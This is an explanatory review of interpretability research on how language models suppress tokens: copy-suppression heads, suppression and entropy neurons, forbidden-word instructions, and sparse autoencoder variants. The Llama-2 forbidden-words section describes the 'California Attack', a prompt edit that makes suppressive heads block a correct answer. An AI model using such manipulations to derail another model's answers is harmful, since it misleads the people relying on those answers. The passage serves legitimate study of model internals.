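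That figure could have another explanation. Because GPT-2 embeds and predicts tokens with the same matrix, the vector for "love is the predicted word" resembles the vector for "love is the current word". A head that attended to earlier copies of the current word, or to any similar vector, might therefore pass the test without responding to predictions. To check this, the team repeated the calculation with E in place of W_U, so that each row represented a token as the current word. If L10H7 only matched similar vectors, tokens should have matched themselves at least as well as before, because both sides of the comparison now used the same set of vectors. They matched much less well. A layer 3 head that does attend to duplicates of the current word showed the reverse pattern. L10H7 therefore responds to what the model is predicting.

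Both tests use idealized inputs, one token's vector at a time, but a real residual stream also contains much other information. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the attended tokens' real vectors with the idealized ones, in texts where the head mattered most, its attention to them typically fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The typical drop was 0.06 with a closer approximation, in which the layers updated each token's vector without information from the rest of the text. The tests on the weights correctly identify what the head attends to, but they leave out some of what makes it attend.

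### How much of the head's effect is copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues tested how much attention head L10H7 does besides copy suppression by deleting everything else from it and measuring how much the model's predictions changed.

The deletion had two parts. First, they kept the head's output from only the 5% of earlier tokens to which the model gave the highest probability of coming next, according to the logit lens, and replaced its output from the rest with an average. Second, for each remaining token, they kept only the part of the output that lay along that token's own unembedding vector, and only if it lowered the token's logit. In the example, the head could then only lower the logit of "love" in response to attending to "love".

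They compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the intact model gives token t a probability of πₜ and the altered model gives it πₜ′, then

D(π‖π′) = Σₜ πₜ log(πₜ / πₜ′)

This is zero when the two distributions are identical. The team averaged it over many texts for two altered models, one in which L10H7 could only suppress copies and one in which they had replaced its entire direct effect with an average. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

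1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed)

Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. If removing the head shifted predictions by an average of 0.1, keeping only copy suppression would shift them by about 0.023. Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

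"Lowers one token" and "raises all the others" can describe the same effect. When L10H7's output is restricted to pushing against the unembedding vectors of words it has attended to, most of its effect remains. "Lowers this word" is therefore a short description of the head's output that loses little, while describing the same output as increases would mean covering 50,256 other tokens.

However, 76.9% sounds more complete than it is. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, as in Xu's measure of half their variance. A remainder of 23.1% in KL divergence therefore corresponds to errors in the logits that are about 48% as large as the head's original effect. Other measures in the paper point the same way:

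| Measure | Share kept by copy suppression alone |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45% |

The last two rows differ because L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, and these cases partly cancel in the average change. Copy suppression explains most of the head's net benefit but less than half of its effect on individual tokens.

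L10H7 scored higher than any other head in the last three layers. However, the restrictions also preserved more than 50% of the effect for many heads that are not negative, so its score of 76.9% should be compared with a baseline well above zero.

### How strongly the head acts, and on which words

Restricting the attention to likely tokens did not change the attention weights. If L10H7 gave 30% of its attention to "love" in the intact model, it still gave 30% in the altered one, so the 76.9% was calculated with the strength of the suppression taken as given. McDougall and colleagues also tried to derive the strength by recalculating the attention to each token from only the part of the residual stream that predicts that token, but the share explained fell to 25%. Including related words and fitting a separate scale and offset for each token in the vocabulary raised it to 61%. In many of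 the worst remaining failures, the real head had attended to a capitalized word that the calculation missed. The team concluded that they had missed occasions for copy suppression and that the head was probably not doing an entirely different job, but they could not say precisely when the head acts or how strongly.

"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" reports that, in the naming task, the part of the residual stream that doesn't point towards the predicted name affects L10H7's attention slightly more than the part that does. The paper doesn't establish what the first part represents.

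Such heads may respond to whether the repeated word is true. Some earlier researchers thought so because L10H7 and its neighbour in layer 11 help GPT-2 resist false statements. A typical prompt starts with the word "Redefine", states that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then repeats the statement without its last word. GPT-2 normally fills in "Indonesian". Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reran this experiment on 10,000 prompts and multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by a factor α. GPT-2 gave the true answer 412 times when unaltered (α = 1) and 5,274 times with α = 10. Strengthening random heads in the same layers had little effect at these values.

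The team then replaced the false statement with the true one, so that the model only had to repeat a fact. Strengthening the heads reduced accuracy, which shows that they lower the scores of copied words whether or not they are true, rather than suppressing falsehoods in particular. GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. When the team strengthened the corresponding heads in Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, its accuracy also fell below 70% at α = 10, and it mostly answered "the" or "also" instead.

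Suppression lowers the probability of the false answer, but other parts of the model determine which tokens gain probability as a result. In about 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, so the model could copy it. With α = 10, it gave the true answer in 71% of those prompts and 23% of the rest. In 45% of the rest, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one.

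How strongly a head suppresses also depends on the subject matter. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that head 5 of layer 24 shifted the model toward the copied answer when it was a place and away from it when it was a language. Averaged over all prompts, the head's effect on the difference between the two answers was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78. A researcher who looked only at the average would have missed this head. They could also miss a head that lowers the scores of tokens on a small fraction of texts and has no effect, or the opposite effect, on the rest.

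The detailed account covers one head in one small model. When McDougall and colleagues applied the attention test to every head in GPT-2 Medium, the two that stood out were among that model's three most negative heads in the naming task. They also found weaker signs of copy suppression in the Pythia models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) searched for copy-suppression heads at successive points in the training of Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It required each head to attend to the right name, lower that name's score directly, and pass tests on both matrices. These four requirements are much stricter than requiring only that a head push against the right answer, which it could do for many other reasons.

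### Why training produces such heads

McDougall and colleagues offered three theories of why negative heads form, and called all of them speculative.

The first idea, hedging, has some support because L10H7 makes the model's predictions more spread out and less overconfident, while most other heads do the reverse. But this could be a side effect of a head that formed for another reason.

The second theory is that suppression corrects copying learned early in training. Many words are more likely to appear in a text once they have already appeared, so a model that is still learning can improve its predictions by copying them indiscriminately. Later heads could then learn to undo the copying where it is wrong. This fits how L10H7 treats function words such as "of". One "of" in a text is weak evidence that another will follow, so there is no reason to copy it, and L10H7 mostly does not suppress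 it.

The third theory is that negative heads counteract a built-in tendency to predict the token the model has just processed. Models that use the same matrix to embed and predict tokens, as GPT-2 does, have this tendency. The theory can't be the full explanation, because the Pythia models use separate matrices and still show copy suppression, although less of it.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) complicates the second theory. It trained small transformers to sort lists and found that one head sometimes became a copy suppressor. This head worked in parallel with the copying head, so it could not read the copying head's output, unlike L10H7 in GPT-2, which comes after the heads that copy. It still helped to calibrate the copying head. Heads can therefore come to suppress copies without detecting and correcting a particular error, at least in a small model with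 a narrow task.

The second theory also makes a prediction about timing, which McDougall and colleagues suggested testing on models saved at different points in training. Dahiya and Blondin provide much of the evidence from such tests in *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026). They gave the Mary and John task to saved versions of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. All three went through an early phase of preferring the wrong name. At its worst, the smallest model chose the right name 31.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its general ability to predict text improved steadily over the same period. Nine other training runs of that model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, had the same dip.

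To find the cause of the wrong answers, Dahiya and Blondin first used a separate set of prompts to pick out heads that appeared to hurt performance at the low point. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated. This moved the model's preference towards the right name at all three sizes. To check that these heads were copying, they changed the information the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name so that it represented the other name. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name, which showed that they were copying whatever name they read there and that, at this stage, copying made the answers worse.

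They then found the head in each fully trained model whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name. In each model, this head attended to the second mention of the repeated name and lowered that name's logit. At the low point, the same head had been doing almost nothing. In the smallest model, it gave the repeated name 0.9% of its attention at the low point, 84.9% a thousand training steps later, and 93.4% at the end.

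Finally, they copied the head's weights from the trained model into the early one and left everything else unchanged. The "gap" in this table is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name.

| Pythia model | Gap at the low point | Gap with the trained head | Share of the eventual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35.3% |
| 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 67.9% |
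| 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 40.5% |

Transplanting a single head reversed the average preference in all three models. The head took the early model's own activations as input, so those activations must already have contained much of the information the head later learned to use.

Copying comes first and causes errors, and suppression follows. This order fits the second theory well, but it doesn't establish that copying causes suppression to form. Dahiya and Blondin note that suppression might become useful only once there is something to suppress, but that the order could also come from the training data. Distinguishing these possibilities would require changing how copying develops during training and seeing whether suppression changes with it.

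The Pythia heads also differ from L10H7 in that they lower the logit of the wrong name on these sentences. L10H7 lowers the logit of the right name, because that is the name the model is about to copy. The measurements show that the Pythia heads attend to a name and reduce its logit, but not that they attend to it because the model is predicting it. They count as suppression on any definition, but as copy suppression only if that prediction is what attracts their attention. The models do not rely on these heads alone to choose the right name. With the suppressing head replaced, the trained models still chose it in 78%, 90% and 99% of cases, in order of size.

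### Forbidden words in Llama-2

Models learn copy suppression from ordinary text. A prompt can also ask for suppression explicitly, by telling the model not to use a word. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) studied how Llama-2, a family of chat models that Meta released that year, follows such an instruction. Each prompt asked for a simple fact, such as which state contains the Golden Gate Bridge, and forbade one word. On average, the odds that the model would give the correct answer were more than 1,000 times lower when that answer was forbidden than when an incorrect one was.

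The smallest version of Llama-2 has 1,057 components that write to the final residual stream at the last position: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward layers. The researchers measured how much each one reduced the probability of the forbidden answer. They needed 35 components, 28 heads and 7 feed-forward layers, to account for the full reduction. Some other components consistently raised that probability. The suppression is spread across many more components than in GPT-2 Small, where a single head explains so much. The 28 heads also differed from each other in where they attended and what they wrote.

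Even the heads with the strongest effects did not carry out the instruction reliably on their own. Some of them lowered the score of whatever token they attended to, and the researchers searched for words other than the forbidden one that these heads would attend to.

This led to what they call the California Attack. They began with a prompt about the Golden Gate Bridge that forbade some other word, and the model correctly answered "California". Then they added "from California" to the general instructions at the start of the prompt. The prompt still didn't forbid "California", but the model now answered "Bay". Some suppressive heads probably attended to the added word and lowered its score as if it had been forbidden.

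The attack worked with only some wordings, and the researchers found no equivalent for the largest Llama-2 model, although 34 of that model's components were suppressive. Still, it shows that a head can contribute to obeying an instruction without representing the instruction accurately. The effect on the forbidden word was very large, but the description "these heads suppress forbidden words" would have led to the wrong prediction here. "Some of these heads suppress whatever they attend to" would have led to a better one. Telling the two descriptions apart requires testing the heads on words they are not supposed to suppress.

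## Neurons and late layers that lower groups of tokens

Unlike an attention head, a neuron always writes along the same direction, so if its function is to lower a particular group of tokens, that group should appear in its negative list. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports many such neurons, mostly in a model's last few layers.

### Three shapes

The team behind that paper studied five copies of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared each neuron's output vector with the unembedding vector of every token, using cosine similarity. This measure ignores the length of the vectors, so tokens with unusually long ones get no advantage. The skewness, kurtosis and variance of the results were enough to pick out three types of neuron automatically:

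| Type | Distribution of effects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, positive skewness | Raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years |
| Suppression | High kurtosis, negative skewness | Lowers tokens that contain an open bracket |
| Partition | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others |

The sign of the skewness shows whether a neuron lowers or raises a small group of tokens, while kurtosis is the same in both cases. If a neuron lowers 350 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the skewness of its effects is about −12 and the kurtosis is about 142. If it raised the same tokens by 1 instead, the skewness would be about +12 and the kurtosis would still be about 142. Real neurons have far noisier effects, but the two measures differ in the same way for them.

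High kurtosis also distinguishes these neurons from Bloom and Lin's "suppression features", whose effects across tokens were skewed but had no distinct tail. The shortest accurate description of the neuron that lowers open brackets is that it suppresses those few tokens.

Such neurons also seem to recur across training runs. The team recorded when each neuron fired over 100 million tokens of text and looked for neurons in the other four models that fired in the same places. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the first model had close matches by their criterion. Almost all of those in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. The matching used only the neurons' activity, so it doesn't prove that the matching neurons lower the same tokens.

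### Why a neuron would lower a likely token

Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. For example, when a neuron that lowers the logits of years is active, the text often continues with a year such as "1970". This seems as counterproductive as an attention head that lowers the logit of the name "Mary" when "Mary" is correct.

The team suggests that these neurons fire when a token from the group is plausible but not certain. That would make sense, since suppressing years, for example, can only matter where the model might otherwise predict a year.

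Labeling a neuron by the texts that activate it can be misleading when the neuron suppresses tokens. The texts for a year-suppressing neuron would be full of places where a year comes next, so the obvious label would be "predicts years". The negative list, which shows the tokens the neuron lowers most, would correct that label.

A model often has several neurons that raise a group of tokens and several that lower the same group. The team explains these neurons as an ensemble in which each one imperfectly estimates whether, say, a year comes next, and the combined estimate is more reliable than any single one. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested part of this idea on words ending in "-ing". They took the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons and trained simple classifiers to tell from their activity whether "ing" would be the next token.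 Groups of neurons did better than single ones. The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model.

Averaging explains why a model would have many such neurons, but not why some of them lower the tokens that the others raise. Suppose two neurons estimate the same thing with independent errors of variance 1. Their average has an error variance of 0.5, while doubling the first and subtracting the second gives the same signal on average but an error variance of 5. Subtraction helps if the errors are shared. If the neurons that raise years also respond to house numbers, a suppression neuron that responds mainly to house numbers could cancel that error. Subtraction could also help if the combined effect of the neurons that raise years is too strong. The finding that suppression neurons fire when their tokens are likely doesn't establish either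 possibility.

### The end of the network

In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons became steadily more common from about halfway through the layers, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons near the very end. Because GPT-2 embeds and predicts tokens with the same matrix, a neuron that removes information about the current word could look as if it were suppressing a prediction. To check for this, the team repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results.

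The paper therefore amends the claim by Geva and colleagues that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts, arguing that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress. The findings conflict less than these claims suggest. Geva and colleagues averaged over layers when they studied how tokens lose the top rank, and they also saw strong negative scores in the last few layers. Because suppression neurons are concentrated there, an average over the whole network can hide them.

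Lad and colleagues counted prediction and suppression neurons in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons were most numerous about 85% of the way through the layers, after which suppression neurons outnumbered them. In the Phi models, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, several times the proportions in GPT-2 and Pythia.

They used these counts in proposing that a model works in four overlapping stages. It combines the pieces of words, works out features of the text, turns those features into candidate predictions, and finally refines the candidates. They call the last stage "residual sharpening" and suggest that suppression neurons remove features the model no longer needs, lower unsuitable tokens, or adjust the model's confidence.

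Suppression makes a prediction more confident when it lowers the runner-up tokens and less confident when it lowers the top token. Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens to successive layers and found that some Pythia models became less certain in the final layers, so "sharpening" is a poor name for what happens there. Their comparison between layers is only correlational, so it doesn't show that the suppression neurons caused the change.

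### Lowering confidence without choosing tokens

Some neurons make the leading token less likely while barely changing the difference between any two logits directly. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found them by looking for neurons with large weights. Training penalized large weights, so a neuron that kept them was probably doing something useful. One of these neurons was in the last layer, so no later layer could be using its output. It had the 15th largest weights in its model, yet its effects on the logits varied less than those of any other neuron.

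The neuron works through the rescaling just before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. The neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding almost ignores. This increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks everything else in the stream and reduces all the differences between logits by the same factor. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the logits gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is unchanged, but the prediction is less certain. Entropy measures this uncertainty, which is why these neurons are called "entropy neurons".

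When the team fixed this neuron at larger and larger values, entropy rose and the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron one layer earlier pointed in nearly the opposite direction and lowered entropy. In some cases, a more active entropy neuron made the prediction more certain, and the team could not explain why.

GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and its unembedding maps about a dozen of them to nearly zero. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. To test the role of rescaling, the researchers replaced each neuron's activity with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, once normally and once with the rescaling factor frozen. Freezing made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons,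 it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

Vocabulary projection also treats the rescaling as fixed, so it misses the main effect of an entropy neuron. A website could still list the neuron's ten lowest tokens, but the list would not show what the neuron does. The token that loses the most probability is usually whichever one the model currently favours.

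This can be a useful hedge. The most influential entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron limited the loss. The neuron is also active in repeated passages, where induction heads make the model very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average during a repetition, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling induction heads made the neuron much less active.

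Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran another test in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They gradually replaced the variable rescaling in GPT-2 models with a fixed one, training the models a little further so that they could adapt. The entropy neurons became inactive, as expected if they work by changing the scale. The models got only slightly worse at predicting text, so either these neurons contribute little overall or other parts of the model can take over.

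The same experiment indicates how much the frozen scale distorts ordinary measurements. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, the usual estimate of a head's direct effect on the correct token was off by 49% of the average size of the true effect. An error that large could easily give a small effect the wrong sign. The estimate had no error in the version with fixed rescaling.

The broader effect of entropy neurons on a model's behaviour is less clear. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Disabling entropy neurons was more likely than disabling random neurons to change which source the model relied on. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after chat training, and concluded that these neurons can't explain why the two versions of a model differ in confidence.

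### Lowering common tokens as a class

Stolfo and colleagues also described "token frequency neurons", which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons move the model's prediction towards or away from the distribution of tokens in general text, which is a sensible prediction when the context offers few clues.

When one neuron in Pythia 410M is more active, it lowers common tokens and raises rare ones, which moves the model's predictions closer to general word frequencies. This happens because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. From the list of lowered tokens alone, a reader would expect the neuron to move predictions away from those frequencies.

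According to Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, these neurons are one sign of something more general. They found a single direction in the residual stream whose vocabulary projection approximately reproduces the logarithms of token frequencies. It exists in models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, though they fitted it only to the most common 70% of tokens. The amount λ of this direction in the final stream enters the prediction as an exponent:

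p(token) ∝ frequency(token)^λ × evidence from the context

If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0 reduces its advantage by a factor of about 32. In ordinary text, λ starts high and falls as the model reads more of a passage. In Llama 3.1 70B it becomes negative, so this part of the prediction lowers the probability of common tokens. They may still be more likely than rare ones, because evidence from the context can raise their probability.

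Any neuron, head or feature can write along this direction. A direction that slightly promotes common tokens will rank rare ones at the bottom. A negative list of obscure word fragments could therefore reflect a real but very general effect that has nothing to do with those particular fragments.

### Neurons that can push both ways

Most of the neurons described so far have a fairly stable sign. In GPT-2, a neuron's activity never falls below about −0.17, so a strongly active neuron always adds its output vector. Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo use gated neurons, which can also subtract their output vectors. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains the consequences.

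A gated neuron compares the residual stream x with two vectors, a gate vector g and an input vector k, and multiplies the results:

s = Swish(g · x) × (k · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

The neuron then adds s · v to the stream, where v is its output vector. Swish(z) is close to zero when z is very negative, slightly negative when z is mildly negative, and close to z when z is large and positive. The other factor, k · x, can be positive or negative.

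Suppose that v lowers the logit of "when" by 0.3 for each unit of activity, which puts "when" at the bottom of the neuron's vocabulary projection. Four different contexts could have these effects:

| g · x | k · x | Activity s | Change in the logit of "when" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | −1.71 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | +1.71 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | +0.16 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | −0.16 |

The odds of "when" relative to an unaffected token fall to 18% of their original value in the first context and rise by a factor of 5.6 in the second. The neuron's weights are the same in all four contexts, so its negative list is too.

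Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron much like this in OLMo-7B. Its output vector lowers "when", among other tokens, but the neuron promotes "when" if the text suggests a time and "when" is not yet a candidate. Another neuron's output vector lowers forms of "again". This neuron often suppresses "again" where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead". But after "once", where "again" is already a plausible continuation, the gate is mildly negative and the neuron makes "again" more likely.

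Reversing the signs of both k and v doesn't change a gated neuron's behaviour, because the two changes cancel. But it swaps the neuron's positive and negative lists and reverses the sign of the skewness. Training normally starts from random weights that are equally likely to have either sign, so the final sign of v is random. Every layer should therefore have about as many left tails as right tails, regardless of what its neurons do. This means the method that identified suppression neurons in GPT-2 can't work for gated neurons from output weights alone.

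Researchers can usually answer the question by looking at the neuron's activity on real text. For many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the strongest activity in one direction was much larger than in the other and often easier to interpret. A negative list for a gated neuron should come with this activity data.

Gerstner and Schütze also measured the cosine similarity between k and v, which the sign problem doesn't affect. In all 12 gated models they studied, the median was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. When the gate is open, a negative value means that the neuron reduces whatever its input vector detects. This fits a late stage that removes things, although they had not yet tested that by disabling neurons. The pattern also doesn't carry over to older models, since in GPT-2 these neurons are mostly in the earlier layers.

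The sign problem limits what one can learn from neuron counts in recent models. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied models that run the same block of layers several times before giving an answer. Each pass through the block tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary model. In Ouro, which has no separate final layers, the repeated block contains the prediction and suppression neurons. After each pass, the block's early layers have to turn a nearly finished prediction back into something the model can work on. Most of the other looped models have these neurons mainly in the final layers, which run only once. The counts suggest that such neurons sit wherever a model turns its internal features into tokens, but in a model built from Llama, the counts can't show which of the neurons are suppressing anything.

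### Correct counts that do not reach the output

Two studies from 2026 looked at suppression by whole layers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked why small models are bad at counting letters. Their prompts had the form "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, did little better than guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1".

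Yet simple classifiers could predict the correct count from the models' activations at the end of the word, with over 80% accuracy in most layers. The logit lens showed the correct answer becoming less probable near the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, Datta and colleagues attributed a loss of about 4% of probability to the second-to-last feed-forward layer, 9% to the last layer's attention heads and 8% to its feed-forward part. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the loss, about 7.5%, came from the last feed-forward layer. Larger models and chat-trained versions showed a similar pattern.

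These numbers don't establish that the late layers lower the probability of the correct answer. They measure the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one, which also widens if a layer promotes "1" and does nothing to "2". The last layer of Qwen2.5-3B raised the probability of the model's top answer by about 30 percentage points, so promotion may be the better description. The researchers also used only prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer has to end up more probable than the correct one.

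The classifiers don't show that the model uses the count, because a researcher can often extract information that a model does not use. In Qwen2.5-3B, the count was harder to read at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, than at the end of the word, so some of the failure may come from information not reaching the end of the prompt. Datta and colleagues found one late attention head that reduced the preference for the correct answer when they copied in its activity from a correctly answered prompt. This is more direct evidence of suppression, but it concerns a single head.

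### Instructions not to use a word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers and forbade the most natural one. The 2,500 prompts included unfinished idioms, such as "Spill the ___", and factual questions. The model broke the rule in 5% of attempts when it would have given the forbidden word less than 20% of the time without the rule, and in 44% when it would have given the word at least 80% of the time.

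Rana then compared successes and failures within this second group, judging each prompt by the model's most likely answer. All numbers are averages, and the contributions are those of the last layer with the instruction in place:

| | Rule followed | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word without the instruction | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Probability with the instruction | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Contribution of attention to the word's logit | −1.2 | −0.8 |
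| Contribution of the feed-forward layer | +9.7 | +12.4 |

Part of the difference between 0.22 and 0.86 follows from the definition of success, since a forbidden word with a low probability is unlikely to be the top answer. The contributions of attention and the feed-forward layer are more informative. Attention lowered the word's logit in both cases, as attention heads did in *Forbidden Facts*. The feed-forward layer raised it in both cases, but by 2.7 less when the model followed the rule. Attention's contribution differed by only 0.4 between the two cases. At least in the last layer, then, the model successfully suppressed the word mostly by promoting it less. A search for components that lower the word's logit would have missed most of this suppression.

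To find out when the instruction takes effect, Rana ran the model with the instruction and replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the one from a run without it. Making this replacement after any of the first 18 of the 28 layers changed almost nothing. In successful cases, making it after the second-to-last layer raised the word's probability by 0.24, and after the last layer by 0.38. The last figure is not evidence of a mechanism, because replacing the final stream restores the answer the model would have given without the instruction. The results from earlier layers are more informative, because they show that little of the instruction's effect is present at the answer position until late in the network. Replacing the output of a single attention layer never changed the probability by more than 0.10.

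In failed cases, removing the instruction's influence from the late layers made the forbidden word less likely. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. This increase was most common for words the model would probably not have used anyway, and mentioning them seems to have primed the model to use them.

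## The case that the negative side is the opposite concept

Some directions seem to have a meaningful group of tokens at each end. For example, feature 2896 of GPT-2 Small raises men's names and titles and lowers "womb", "girls" and "sisters". One explanation is that the direction is a gender axis, with "more male" at one end and "more female" at the other. If so, the negative list describes the other half of the concept and is as informative as the positive list.

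The idea that opposite directions represent opposite concepts is older than large language models. In early word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Adding the reverse difference, "man" minus "woman", to "queen" gives a vector close to "king". Researchers still build directions by subtraction. The difference-in-means method subtracts a model's average activation on texts that show one side of a concept from its average on texts that show the other. Both ends of such a direction have a meaning because someone chose them. It is much less clear whether both ends of a direction found by an SAE have a meaning, since nobody chose them.

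### Why an ordinary SAE splits an axis

The activity of an SAE feature is never negative, so one feature cannot represent both ends of an axis. Suppose a model represents pressure along a direction d, adding 2d when the pressure is too high and −2d when it is too low. A feature with direction d can supply 2d with an activity of 2, but it would need an activity of −2 to supply −2d. The SAE therefore needs a second feature with direction −d. The second feature's positive list is the first one's negative list, and the first feature never adds −d.

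Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues tested this in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial data made from 128 axes that could take either sign. They used a gated SAE, which decides whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. For each side of the axes, they calculated the factor that best converts the SAE's estimates into the true values. The ideal is 1, and a factor near 0 means the estimates are useless. With 128 features, the factors were 0.59 for the positive side and −0.05 for the negative side. With 256 features, enough for two per axis, they were 1.02 and 1.04. An ordinary SAE that is too small for the data can lose one end of an axis altogether.

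### Keeping the largest activations of either sign

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), who propose an alternative in *AbsTopK*, argue that this restriction breaks up concepts such as male and female and may help explain why difference-in-means often steers models better than SAE features do.

They start from the problem that an SAE approximately solves. Given a matrix D of feature directions and a constant vector b, the aim is to find activities z that minimise

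½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and R(z) is a penalty or rule that keeps most activities at zero. A standard algorithm alternates between reducing the error and moving to nearby activities that suit R. If it starts from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the error-reducing step gives

u = Dᵀ(x − b)

which measures how far the activation points along each direction. An SAE does this once, with learned weights in place of Dᵀ and b. Its activation function then does the job of the other step, so the choice of R determines the activation function.

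If R allows at most k non-zero activities and no negative ones, the result is TopK, a common type of SAE that keeps the k largest values. Zhu and colleagues drop the ban on negative activities. The SAE then needs the z closest to u with at most k non-zero entries. Setting entry i to zero adds uᵢ²/2 to the cost, so the best choice is to keep the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. For k = 2, the two methods give:

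| Feature | u | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The team trained TopK, AbsTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. JumpReLU zeroes every activity below a threshold. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. It also scored best in all eight settings on two tests of whether an SAE separates concepts. One of these tests starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender because its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. Researchers then remove the gender features and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. AbsTopK recovered 18–35% of it, compared with 14–27% for TopK. Other tests gave mixed results. In classifying texts from a few features, AbsTopK came first in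 six settings and last in two.

Zhu and colleagues tried to steer models to handle harmful requests more safely without losing general knowledge. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a safety test, followed by scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Higher is better for both.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
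| Qwen3 4B, layer 20 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

AbsTopK did better than TopK throughout and about as well as difference-in-means, which needs labelled examples. This makes it useful, but the scores are weak evidence that its features have opposite meanings at their two ends. The safety test measures movement in only one direction. The comparison of reconstruction error also favours AbsTopK because each of its features can be used with either sign. All the SAEs for a given model had the same number of features, so AbsTopK had twice as many directions to choose from. That would help even if the two ends of every feature were unrelated.

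The direct evidence that the negative side has the opposite meaning comes from one example. Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used "man" or "woman", and found a feature that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They did not count how many features behave like this.

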